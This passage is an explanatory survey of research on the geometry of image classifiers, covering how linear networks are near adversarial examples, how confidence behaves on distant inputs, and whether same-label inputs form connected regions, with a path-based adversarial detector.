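This local response makes RBF units generalise poorly. A digit shifted by a few pixels can be so far from the stored centre that the unit hardly responds to it. Goodfellow and colleagues described a trade-off in which linear units respond to more of the inputs they should, but also to many they should not. They tried to get the benefits of both with deep networks of RBF and other quadratic units, but every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist adversarial perturbations had a high error even on its training set. A likely reason is that the gradient of exp(−γr²) contains the same factor exp(−γr²),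 so an example far from a unit's centre gives almost no signal for moving that centre. A ReLU that is on passes the gradient through unchanged.

### Other units and newer architectures

The output of a network built from bounded units, such as the tanh or sigmoid function, cannot grow without limit, because each unit levels off. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units each on x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued in straight lines, and the sigmoid network levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A classifier whose outputs level off can still be very confident. If the gap between two logits levelled off at 20, the confidence would be 99.9999998%.

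The third network used GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU common in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A GELU network has no linear pieces, so the counting argument does not apply, but each unit approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other. The network's output grew in both directions, with a slope of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, because units with positive input weights dominate on the right and those with negative input weights dominate on the left. At x = 200 its output was about 1,100, whereas x² is 40,000. In a wider test, 14 of 15 networks grew on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights, so every unit approached zero on the left and the output became constant there, as in the toy network.

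Periodic units do not reliably avoid the problem either. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) tested networks with periodic activations, and with "snake" activations, x + sin²(ax), on periodic signals. The networks consistently failed to continue the signals beyond the training range. When the frequency a was trainable, training often increased it until the unit acted as an almost linear component with a fast ripple on top.

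Many recent architectures also multiply features together. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these designs, which include several language models. If each layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, a stack of N layers computes a polynomial of degree up to 2^N, which can grow much faster than a straight line. Gated linear units, a common variant, multiply one weighted sum by the sigmoid of another. Far along a ray, the sigmoid approaches 0 or 1, so in most directions the product becomes linear.

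Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, can stop the logits from growing without limit. It rescales the features of each input to a fixed spread, so if it comes just before the final weighted sum, the logits are bounded and making the input larger eventually has little effect on them. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits, because after training it applies fixed constants and is just another affine step. Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers inherit the limits of the feed-forward networks inside them, but they restrict the claim of unlimited growth to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. These results therefore do not imply that confidence tends to 1 for a transformer with a final normalisation layer.

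### Evidence that predictions drift to a constant

The strongest evidence against confident extrapolation comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They compared predictions with the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would minimize average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each label in the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get 10%.

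"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" trained convolutional networks and a transformer on eight data sets and tested them on increasingly strange inputs, such as blurred faces, sketches of ImageNet objects, and product reviews by unfamiliar users. The paper measured strangeness by how easily a separate, simple classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The stranger the inputs, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the optimal constant, which is the single prediction that minimizes average loss on the training data. Networks that predicted a number together with its uncertainty predicted higher uncertainty on stranger inputs, so the outputs were not just shrinking towards zero.

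Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the network's features. Trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training images lie mostly along them. The features of unfamiliar images lie less along those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. Eventually the biases, the constants added at each layer, dominate the output. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining biases produced an output very close to the optimal constant. The same pattern appeared in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation, so normalisation cannot be the cause.

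The finding of Kang and colleagues is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues because the first concerns an input's direction and the second its length. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by α multiplies every logit by α, so each logit is the length of the input times a factor that depends only on its direction. Kang and colleagues found that this factor tends to be small in unfamiliar directions, and their theoretical analysis considers only inputs of length at most 1. Hein and colleagues proved that even when the factor is small, a long enough input produces a confident prediction. Suppose the logits of a two-class network differ by 6 for a photograph and by 0.75 for a noise image of the same length. The network has 68% confidence in its label for the noise, not far from the 50% of a constant answer. If we make the noise eight times as large, the gap grows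 to 6 and the confidence to 99.8%.

For inputs within the normal range of pixel values, the drift is probably the better guide to average behaviour, but it is often incomplete. The 82.5% confidence in smoothed noise on CIFAR-10 is lower than the confidence in real photographs, but still far above 10%. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they tested a network that estimates age from faces, its predictions drifted towards the constant when they blurred the pictures but away from it when they added impulse noise, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

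### From distant inputs back to small perturbations

The other exception was FGSM. Its adversarial digits were easy to tell from ordinary ones, so they counted as unfamiliar by Kang and colleagues' measure, but the network's predictions for them moved further from the optimal constant. Their features were also larger in every layer than those of the original digits. The attack seems to push an image towards the directions that the weights amplify most, whereas changes made without using the weights tend to lead away from those directions. A network's typical behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on inputs that an attacker chooses.

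There is some evidence that overconfidence far from the training data is connected to adversarial examples. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise, and this also lowered their confidence on adversarial examples, even though none were used in training. Mean confidence on adversarial examples fell from 100% to 37% on SVHN and from 100% to 63% on CIFAR-10, but only from 99.9% to about 85% on MNIST. Lower confidence makes an attack easier to detect but does not make the predicted label correct.

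Goodfellow and colleagues attributed both noise errors and adversarial examples to linearity, but evidence that linearity causes one does not establish that it causes the other. An adversarial perturbation may change each pixel by one or two brightness steps, while the confident predictions in the theorem can require an input many times larger in magnitude than any image. We could alter a network so that all its logits fall to zero outside the box of possible images. The network would then have no confidence in its predictions on distant inputs, but every adversarial example inside the box would remain.

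## How linear is a network between an image and its adversarial example?

FGSM uses the gradient at the image as if the loss were linear over the whole step. Two claims could justify this. The stronger one is that the image and its adversarial example lie on the same linear piece, so one affine function gives the exact logits at both. The weaker one is that the line between them crosses many pieces, but the affine functions on those pieces are so similar that the gradient at the image still predicts the logits well. A gradient attack can work even if the stronger claim is false, and evidence against that claim is not necessarily evidence against the weaker one.

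### The trace of ten logits

A plot by Goodfellow and colleagues is relevant to both claims. It shows how all ten logits of an undefended maxout network change with ε, over positive and negative values, as an image of a 4 is moved along the FGSM direction. Goodfellow and colleagues described the curves as "conspicuously piecewise linear". The network gave the right label only over a narrow range around the original image, and the logits became extreme once the picture stopped looking like a digit.

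A maxout network's architecture guarantees that its logits are piecewise linear along every line, whatever the network has learned. The plot also shows that the straight stretches are long enough to see. But it covers much larger steps than an adversarial example needs, so a cluster of small bends close to the digit would be hard to notice.

### Finding every bend on a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced a method called ExactLine that finds every bend between two chosen inputs. Their example is a toy network that takes a person's age and yearly income, in thousands of dollars, and returns a loan-approval score and a premium:

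score = max(0, −1.7·age + 1.0·income + 3)

premium = max(0, 2.0·age − 1.3·income + 3).

A 20-year-old who earns $30,000 expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 by age 30, so their age and income follow a straight line. Along this line, the first weighted sum before the ReLUs goes from −1 to 2, and the second goes from 4 to −2. Both change at a constant rate, so a sum that goes from a to b passes zero at the fraction a/(a − b) of the way, which is one third for the first and two thirds for the second. ExactLine cuts the line at these two places.

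| Age | Score | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 23⅓ | 0 | 2 |
| 26⅔ | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 |

Between neighbouring rows both outputs follow straight lines, so these four points describe the network exactly at every age from 20 to 30.

For a deeper network, ExactLine repeats the procedure on each stretch. Suppose a second layer contains the unit max(0, score − premium). At the four points, score − premium is −4, −2, 1 and 2, so it changes sign only in the middle stretch, two thirds of the way along. That adds a cut at an age of about 25.6. Later layers only subdivide the pieces made by earlier layers. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) describes this process for the whole input space.

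With l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of linear pieces on a line grows at most in proportion to d^l. In practice most units never switch along a given line, and the method often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Restricting the count to a line makes an exact answer practical, because counting the pieces in the whole input space would take exponential time.

### How many pieces does the attack cross?

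Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They drew one line from each test image to an FGSM example that the network classified differently, and another to a copy of the image with a random perturbation of the same size. For each line they computed the density, which is the number of linear pieces per unit of distance. In one case, where the attack changed the network's label from bird to cat, the density was 212.6 in the FGSM direction and 129.5 in the random direction.

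For ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio between the two densities was 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. The middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76 on MNIST and from 1.60 to 2.02 on CIFAR-10. So for about a quarter of the MNIST images, the attack crossed no more bends than random noise did.

In the slides for their conference talk, Sotoudeh and Thakur write that the surroundings of an image often contain thousands of linear pieces. They had expected few if the network were mostly linear. In a separate experiment, three convolutional networks averaged about 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces on lines from a completely black picture to a CIFAR-10 test image. Changing every value by 3% of the pixel range covers about a seventeenth of the distance from black to mid-grey. If the bends were evenly spread, a perturbation of that size would cross about 150 to 840 pieces, depending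 on the network.

This is enough to reject the stronger claim. Sotoudeh and Thakur go further and conclude that they have falsified the core assumption of the linear explanation, and that adversarial directions are unusually nonlinear. The first conclusion relies on their reading that the explanation assumes an image and its adversarial example share a linear piece. But Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that networks behave "in very linear ways", and their own plot shows bends.

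The higher density of bends in the FGSM direction is also weaker evidence against linearity than it looks. A perturbation that matches the weights moves the inputs of many units further than noise of the same size does, so we should expect it to switch more of them. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 inputs, the √n advantage over random noise is a factor of about 55. If a deep network comes anywhere near that factor, the FGSM direction has far fewer bends per unit of change in the score, even with 1.78 times as many bends overall.

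### Small bends and large bends

What matters for the weaker claim is how much the gradient changes along the line. Let f be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of a wrong one, let g be its input gradient, and let η be the perturbation. At a fraction t of the way along the segment, f changes at the rate g(x + tη)·η. Adding up these rates gives the exact change in f, and subtracting the linear prediction g(x)·η leaves the error:

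error = ∫₀¹ [g(x + tη) − g(x)]·η dt.

In a ReLU network the gradient is constant on each piece, so the integral becomes a sum. If piece i takes up a share wᵢ of the segment and has gradient gᵢ, and g₀ is the gradient at the image, then

error = Σ wᵢ (gᵢ − g₀)·η, and |error| ≤ ‖η‖ · Σ wᵢ ‖gᵢ − g₀‖,

with lengths in the L2 norm. For a perturbation with max norm ε, the corresponding bound is ε times the weighted average of the sum of the absolute entries of gᵢ − g₀. The number of pieces does not appear in either bound.

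In the two-pixel ReLU network, a single bend is enough to make linear extrapolation give the wrong label. At (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.9 and the gradient is (1, 1). If the gradient stayed constant, lowering both pixels by 0.3 would reduce the score to 0.3 and leave the label bright. But a third of the way along, the line enters a piece with gradient (3, 1). The remaining two thirds contribute an error of ⅔ × (2, 0)·(−0.3, −0.3) = −0.4, so the true score is −0.1 and the label is dark. By contrast, if a line crosses 1,000 pieces whose slopes are all within 10% of the starting slope, the error is at most 10% of the predicted change.

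Bends tend to be small in a large network because neighbouring pieces share most of their computation. Usually only one unit switches at a crossing, and the gradient changes only by that unit's contribution. These changes can still add up. Suppose each of 400 switches changes the slope along the line by 1% of its starting value. The slope typically changes by about 20% in total if the signs are random, and by 400% if they all agree.

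Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the assumption they had tested was "stronger than necessary", and ran a second test relevant to the weaker claim. They compared the gradient at the image with the gradient on every piece between the image and its FGSM example, and weighted each relative error by the width of the piece. The error averaged more than 250% across the images. They concluded that the linear approximation at the image, the tangent plane, does not fit the network well in these regions.

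This objection is more serious than the one about the number of pieces, but it concerns the whole gradient, while the prediction error depends only on the component along η. An average change of 250% is therefore compatible with very different errors. Suppose the perturbation points along the gradient at the image, and the gradient then gains an extra part 2.5 times its original length. If the extra part is perpendicular to the perturbation, the linear prediction remains exact. If it points in a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, typically only about 1/55 of its length lies along the perturbation, and the prediction is off by about 5%. If it points opposite to the perturbation, the score moves in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

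Some researchers treat part of the gradient as local noise. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, average ten randomly sampled gradients and use the result as an axis for plotting labels around an image. Averaging helps only if gradients at nearby points vary but share a common component. Comparing the actual and predicted changes in the logits along each FGSM line would settle how linear the networks Sotoudeh and Thakur studied are along those lines.

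### The standard measure of local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define a measure that takes the worst direction into account. For a loss ℓ and a size limit ε, it is the largest error of the linear prediction anywhere within that limit:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

A small γ means that the gradient at x predicts the loss well throughout the neighbourhood. They estimate the maximum with a 50-step gradient search for the perturbation where the linear prediction has the largest error. The search can miss the true maximum, so the estimate is a lower bound on γ. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses the same error at a single perturbation, which needs much less computation but does not measure the worst case.

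From the definition it follows that, for every perturbation within the limit,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The loss can therefore rise a lot only if the gradient predicts a large rise or the linear prediction is badly wrong. A network with a small γ and a small gradient has a nearly constant loss around the image, so local linearity alone does not make a network fragile.

Measuring the loss instead of the logits can make a network look more nonlinear than it is. For example, suppose an exactly linear classifier with two labels has a score gap of 5 in favour of the right one, and a perturbation changes the gap to −5. The loss, log(1 + e^(−F)) for a gap of F, rises from 0.007 to 5.007. Extrapolating from the gradient at the image gives a rise of only 0.067, because the loss is almost flat where the classifier is confident and correct. By this measure the classifier is far from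 linear. FGSM still finds its worst perturbation exactly, because the flatness shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, and FGSM ignores the gradient's length.

### Does the gradient predict the distance?

An attacker can get the distance to the boundary wrong and still succeed if the direction is good enough. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested distance and direction separately. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 wavelet coefficients as inputs instead of pixels. These coefficients summarise patterns of light and dark at different scales. The network used a smooth activation function, so it had no linear pieces, and all of its nonlinearity came from gradual changes in the gradient.

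For each image, they searched for the closest point where the two labels had equal scores. This optimisation problem is difficult and solvers aren't guaranteed to find the true minimum, but different solvers almost always converged to the same point. They then compared the distance to this point with the usual first-order estimate, which is the score gap at the image divided by the length of the gap's gradient.

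The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images closer than 0.01 to the boundary, and by a factor that reached 20 or more for images further away. The score must have fallen much more slowly on the way to the boundary than at the image. In the two-pixel ReLU network, the estimate was too large.

Following the gradient worked much better. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed its direction until the label changed, they crossed the boundary at an average of 1.06 times the shortest distance they had found. If the boundary were flat, a path 6% longer than the shortest one would be about 19 degrees away from it. The angle between the gradient and the shortest path tended to grow with distance, and for 7% of the images the line along the gradient left the range of valid pictures before it reached the boundary.

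Yousefzadeh and O'Leary regard linear approximations to decision boundaries as inadequate, and describe even the first-order direction as "not so reliable". This is a fair judgement for measuring a network's robustness, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 20 is of little use and the error varies from image to image. An attacker has an easier task, because a line search along the gradient corrects the error in distance with a few evaluations of the network, and a perturbation that is 6% longer than necessary is still an adversarial example.

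The result comes from one small network with 84% accuracy and far fewer inputs than an ordinary image classifier, so the figure of 1.06 may not hold for larger networks. But the result shows that a gradient can indicate a good direction even when it is nearly useless for predicting distance. A one-step attack works as long as the slope along its direction keeps the right sign for most of the way and does not become too small.

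### Recent measurements, including transformers

Many current image models use smooth activations, so they have no linear pieces to count. The integral for the prediction error still applies, and a network's output can still be compared directly with its linear prediction. *Beyond Local Linearity* (Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. It studies encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a feature vector, from which a last layer can compute logits.

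For a step of length s in a random direction u, they measured how far the features moved and compared this with the movement that the gradients of the features predict. They squared both distances, averaged each over the directions, and took the ratio:

r(s) = average of ‖Φ(x + su) − Φ(x)‖² / (s² · average of ‖Ju‖²).

Here Φ(x) is the feature vector and J is the matrix of its rates of change at the image. A ratio of 1 means the features moved as far as predicted, and a ratio of 4 means they moved about twice that far. The ratio is exactly 1 within a single linear piece of a ReLU network.

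They used 64 ImageNet photographs, 2,048 directions for each, and 17 step lengths between 0.01 and 100 in the L2 norm. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by one brightness level gives a perturbation of length about 1.5, so the step lengths range from well below to well above the size of a barely visible perturbation. The encoders included ResNet-50 (a convolutional network with ReLUs), ConvNeXt-Tiny (a newer convolutional design), and two vision transformers, one of them trained on synthetic images.

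For all the trained encoders, the ratio stayed near 1 for the smallest steps, rose above 1 as the steps became longer, peaked and then fell. The height and position of the peak varied with the network and the images. Transformers are thus linear over short distances in the same sense as convolutional networks, and depart from linearity in a similar way.

The peak appears to come from learning. It was absent in encoders with random weights, and in smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 it appeared early in training. When Szymkowiak and colleagues shuffled the training labels, a network still learned to reproduce 89.5% of them, but no comparable peak formed. It is not known why meaningful labels produce the peak, but training may make features insensitive to small changes close to realistic images and less so farther away. The gradient at the image would then understate the network's response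 at larger distances, whereas in the ship-and-plane network it overstated the fall in the score. The direction of the error evidently depends on the network and on what one measures.

*Semantic Router* (2025), a paper on attacks against models that combine images with language, compares the models' image features with a first-order prediction. In every model tested, the features also change in a clearly near-linear way over small steps, but the prediction's errors become significant as the steps grow. The test starts from the adversarial perturbation and adds the image to it at increasing strength, so it does not follow the usual path from an image to its adversarial example.

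Most large-scale tests use random directions. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), for instance, checks on 10,000 ImageNet images whether the loss at a mixture of two randomly perturbed copies of an image equals the same mixture of their losses. The error was about a hundred times larger for an ordinarily trained model than for models trained to be robust. Such tests provide little information about the path an attack takes, because so little of a random step lies along any one direction. Even Szymkowiak and colleagues' longest steps, of length 100, move the image only about 0.26 along a given adversarial direction. Their ratio also compares only how far the features moved with how far they were predicted to move, so it would still be 1 if the features moved the predicted distance in a different direction.

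## Are all inputs with the same label joined in one region?

A network can be nearly linear around every image and still divide the inputs that share a label among many separate regions. The exclusive-or network does this with only three linear pieces. Researchers have to check labels over much longer distances, along paths from one photograph to another, to find out whether trained image classifiers do it too.

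A region is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path inside it. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) proved that certain narrow networks can only have connected regions, but the proof does not cover wider networks. Fawzi and colleagues considered the question too complex for theory alone, so they wrote an algorithm that looks for a path between two given inputs.

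### How the search for a path works

The algorithm starts with two inputs that have the same label.

1. It takes their midpoint. If the network gives the midpoint a different label, the algorithm adds the smallest perturbation that restores the original one.
2. It joins the midpoint to each input with a straight line and checks the label at closely spaced points. The spacing is about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two original inputs.
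3. If every label is right, the search ends. Otherwise the algorithm repeats the procedure on each half.

The finished path is made of straight segments joining anchor points, which are the midpoints the algorithm inserted, whether or not it had to move them.

The two-pixel ReLU network labels both (0.1, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.1) dark, but it labels their midpoint, (0.525, 0.525), bright. The nearest dark points are about 0.135 from the midpoint, just beyond (0.444, 0.417). The line from there to (0.1, 0.95) still passes through bright points, so the algorithm has to split that line and repair it again.

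Fawzi and colleagues ran the search on CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 pairs of each of these kinds:

- two validation images with the same predicted label;
- a validation image and an adversarial example, made by perturbing a picture of something else until it received the same label;
- a validation image and random noise of about the same length as an image, again perturbed until it received the same label.

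The search found a path for every pair. Fawzi and colleagues concluded in the 2017 version of the work that a path "always exists", but wrote in the 2018 version only that "evidence hints" at this. They give figures only for CaffeNet, but report similar results for three deeper convolutional networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

The pairs that include an adversarial example count against the old idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. If an adversarial example labelled "puma" lay in its own pocket, no path of puma-labelled inputs could connect it to a photograph of a puma.

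### How far the paths stray from a straight line

The paths had ten anchor points on average, and they were hardly longer than the straight lines that they replaced. Fawzi and colleagues measured this with the ratio

D = (total length of the path) / (straight-line distance),

which averaged 1 + 10⁻⁴ over the three kinds of pair.

An excess length of 0.01% leaves room for a larger detour than one might think. Let L be the straight-line distance, and suppose that the path makes one symmetric detour, through a point at height h above the midpoint. By Pythagoras, its length is

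2·√((L/2)² + h²) ≈ L·(1 + 2h²/L²).

Setting 2h²/L² to 10⁻⁴ gives h ≈ 0.007L, so the path is never further from the line than about 0.7% of the distance between its end points. No other path with the same length and end points gets further from the line, and a path that divides the excess length among several detours stays closer.

If two photographs typically differ by 0.3 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, a detour of 0.7% changes each value by about 0.002, or half a brightness step, which nobody could see. In the two-pixel network, the shortest dark path between the two points above must go around both bends in the boundary, which makes it 3.4% longer than the straight line. Two-dimensional drawings of winding regions therefore give a poor idea of the paths between photographs.

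The detours are small, but without them the paths would leave the region. In one example, the straight line between two ImageNet photographs with the same label passed through four other classification regions.

### Connected but not convex

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Any weighted average of its points, with positive weights that add up to 1, is then also inside. Fawzi and colleagues tested three ImageNet networks on random mixtures of this kind, made from validation images with the same label. A mixture of two images kept the label about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually lost it.

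A single failure shows that a region is not convex. The 80% average also means that at most about 80% of the straight lines can lie entirely inside a region, because each such line contributes only successes to the average.

Pairs do much better than larger groups. This is possible because the lines between three photographs form a triangle, and the label can stay the same along all three sides but change in the middle, where all three photographs contribute.

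Results for newer networks are similar. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested six ImageNet classifiers. For each one, they took 1,000 sets of four images, each set sharing one label, and mixed the four images over a two-dimensional grid of proportions. Every tested mixture kept the label in only 6.5% of the sets for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and in 41.5% for the transformer Swin-T, the highest of the six. They also used the path search of Fawzi and colleagues to join the four images of each set in a loop, as the first step in a test for holes. Their final collection has 6,000 four-sided loops, which adds 24,000 successful paths, some of them in transformers.

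### The repair is itself an attack

When the algorithm repairs a midpoint, it solves the same problem as the 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues, which usually needs only a tiny perturbation. We would therefore expect the algorithm to be able to return a midpoint to the region by moving it very little. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar repair and notes its resemblance to the search for adversarial examples. The discovery of almost straight paths is thus, to some extent, a restatement of the fact that adversarial perturbations are small.

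The algorithm repairs only the anchor points, not the stretches between them. If each repaired midpoint sat in a tiny pocket, any line out of the pocket would lose the label almost at once, and the algorithm would have to keep halving until it had repaired thousands of points on each path. It needed about ten. An average stretch covers about 9% of the distance between the two inputs, while the path strays from the straight line by at most 0.7%. A perturbation that repairs one point must therefore also work, when scaled down, for a long row of neighbouring points. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar breadth around single images.

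Repairs of this kind can also fail. Swaminathan and Akgün used a similar repair step to try to fill in loops. They filled all 2,000 loops in trained CIFAR-100 networks, but 643 of 1,520 loops in networks with random weights remained unfinished.

The paths are evidence that the parts of a region are connected, but not that the connection is wide. The smallest perturbation that restores a label ends at the decision boundary, so a repaired anchor point lies only just inside the region, and another tiny change could push it out.

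### Straight lines between real images

Using only unaltered images and the straight lines between them avoids the objection about repairs. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did this with their ship-and-plane network. They drew a line between every pair of correctly classified ship images in the test set, and 89% of the lines stayed entirely in the ship class. Even the least connected image had such lines to 220 others. When the direct line between two images left the class, a chain of lines through other ship images always connected them within it. Training images gave similar results.

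This is the cleanest evidence that many images with one label lie in a single connected region, because it involves no adversarial perturbation. But the task was easy because there were only two labels. A mixture of two ships could be misclassified only as a plane, whereas an ImageNet classifier has 999 possible wrong labels. The network also took 200 wavelet coefficients as input instead of full images.

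Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that the ship region is star-shaped, meaning that it contains a point from which the straight line to every other point in the region stays inside it. Their figures do not establish this, because chains of such lines can link all the ships even if no single point has a direct line to every other.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found another kind of long straight line. Their method starts from an image and moves it towards a picture from a different class, while keeping the network's confidence in the original label high. A person would no longer give the resulting image that label. Confidence also stays high along the whole straight line back to the starting image. They describe the high-confidence part of a region as star-like, with an extraordinarily large number of limbs that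 reach towards images of other classes. The end points of these lines came from a search, as the repaired anchor points did, so they are not a random sample of the region.

A flat slice through the input space can make a connected region look disconnected, because patches that are separate in the slice may join outside it. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) samples the plane through three images and counts the separate patches of constant label. In the two-pixel square, for example, the line between the two dark points is bright in the middle, although the dark region is connected. A count of patches therefore indicates how often a direct route between inputs with the same label leaves their region, but not whether a detour could stay inside it.

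### Bending the whole path at once

In *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, Gu and Borovykh (2023) looked for paths between inputs with the nudged elastic band method. The method starts with a row of points on the straight line between two inputs. It repeatedly moves the points to lower the network's loss for the desired class, while a spring-like force between neighbours keeps them spread out. The aim is a path whose highest loss is as low as possible.

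They tested 25 pairs of images on a ResNet-50 that they had adapted to CIFAR-10. They tried to join both the images themselves and the network's internal features, which are the values that one layer passes to the next.

| Space | Straight path | Only a curved path | No path found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input images | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Features after the first layer | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Features at the last layer | 25 | 0 | 0 |

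The last row is a mathematical result. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) gives the standard proof that every class occupies a convex set of last-layer features. Each logit is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant, so the difference between two logits changes at a constant rate along a straight line. If the difference is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere in between. The proof does not carry over to the input space because the earlier layers usually bend a straight line between two images.

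In the input space, 19 of 25 pairs is 76%, close to the limit of about 80% from the mixture test. The lower count after the first layer could easily be due to chance, since there were so few pairs. Gu and Borovykh call for tests on more pairs, on misclassified images and on other data sets before anyone draws strong conclusions.

### Paths on which the network stays confident

Requiring a path to keep the same label is a weak condition, because a class can have the highest logit and still receive a low probability. Vrabel and colleagues required the loss for the class to stay below 0.001 along the path, which corresponds to a probability above 99.9%.

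They chose pairs of ImageNet photographs that GoogLeNet classified with very high confidence and tested 1,000 points on the line between them. If the loss rose along the line, they took the point where it was highest and adjusted it by gradient descent. The adjustment could only move the point at right angles to the line, and they penalised large changes and differences between neighbouring pixels. In one example, the largest pixel value in the adjustment was between 1% and 5% of the largest value in the image. The new path ran straight from one photograph to the adjusted point, and straight from there to the other photograph. One round was usually enough for a pair of photographs, and a further round could remove any smaller rises in the loss that remained.

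Vrabel and colleagues also connected two synthetic images, both made from noise by raising the network's score for "golf ball". One partly resembled a golf ball, while the other was a fine-grained pattern without recognisable content. After a single adjustment, the loss was almost zero along the whole path. This result covers only one pair, but it is consistent with the earlier result for perturbed noise.

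Adversarial examples were harder to connect than real images. In one test, Vrabel and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a revolver until the network confidently labelled it a golf ball. To connect it to a real image of a golf ball, they had to adjust both halves of the path repeatedly. They then measured the highest loss on the straight line between the two images in each pair, using 5,000 pairs of real images and 5,000 pairs of a real image and an adversarial example.

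| Pair | Median highest loss | Median rise above the less confident end point |
|---|---|---|
| Real and real | 1.79 | 0.47 |
| Real and adversarial | 5.99 | 5.30 |

The loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, so we can convert each rise in loss into a ratio of probabilities. At the worst point, the probability of the class is 63% of its value at the less confident end point for the median real pair, and 0.5% for the median pair with an adversarial example.

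A likely reason is that the perturbation fades along the line. Halfway between the golf ball and the altered revolver, the picture is an equal mix of the two objects, with the perturbation at half strength. The weakened perturbation may no longer outweigh the remaining evidence for a revolver. Repairing the path makes up for this loss. The result is compatible with the nearly straight paths that Fawzi and colleagues found for adversarial examples, because a tiny detour can be enough to get around a high barrier.

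### Using the barriers to detect attacks

Vrabel and colleagues used this difference to build a detector. For each class, they chose one reference image with a low loss. The detector draws a line from a new image to the reference image for its predicted class and records the loss along it. It combines this loss curve with the image's sorted logits and compares the result with examples of ordinary and adversarial images.

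They tested the detector on a VGG-16 network against FGSM and four other attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for a short perturbation that just crosses the boundary. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of the best of five older detectors in each case.

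| Attack | CIFAR-10, new detector | CIFAR-10, best older | CIFAR-100, new detector | CIFAR-100, best older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.8% | 99.6% | 67.3% | 99.5% |
| BIM | 95.2% | 99.2% | 84.3% | 97.1% |
| PGD | 91.8% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 97.0% |
| DeepFool | 91.4% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.7% | 86.8% | 92.9% | 89.0% |

On the two more advanced attacks, Vrabel and colleagues' method beats the others in three of four comparisons. They report that it wins on both attacks, but an older method does better against DeepFool on CIFAR-100. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the new detector, because they tuned it once for all the attacks, whereas the older ones had separate settings for each. They attribute its weakness against FGSM to the fact that this attack raises the loss for the correct class without aiming at a particular wrong one, which makes the barrier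 less distinct.

The benchmark does not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could search for a perturbation that also keeps the loss low on the line to the reference image. The results are therefore evidence that ordinary images differ geometrically from the images these attacks produce, but they do not show that the detector would work as a defence.

### What a sampled path can miss

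All these studies check labels or losses at separate points, and the label could change between them. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that their search gives no formal guarantee, but they consider the sampling conservative. For photographs that differ by 0.3 per value, neighbouring samples are less than a hundredth of a brightness step apart. But Sotoudeh and Thakur found thousands of linear pieces on lines across the input space of much smaller networks, so 10,000 samples may miss many of the pieces in a large network.

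Yousefzadeh and O'Leary chose the spacing between samples using a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change with distance. If the gap between two scores is 2 at some point and can change by at most 100 per unit of distance, the label cannot change within 0.02 of that point. They made the steps small enough that treating the output as linear between samples caused negligible error.

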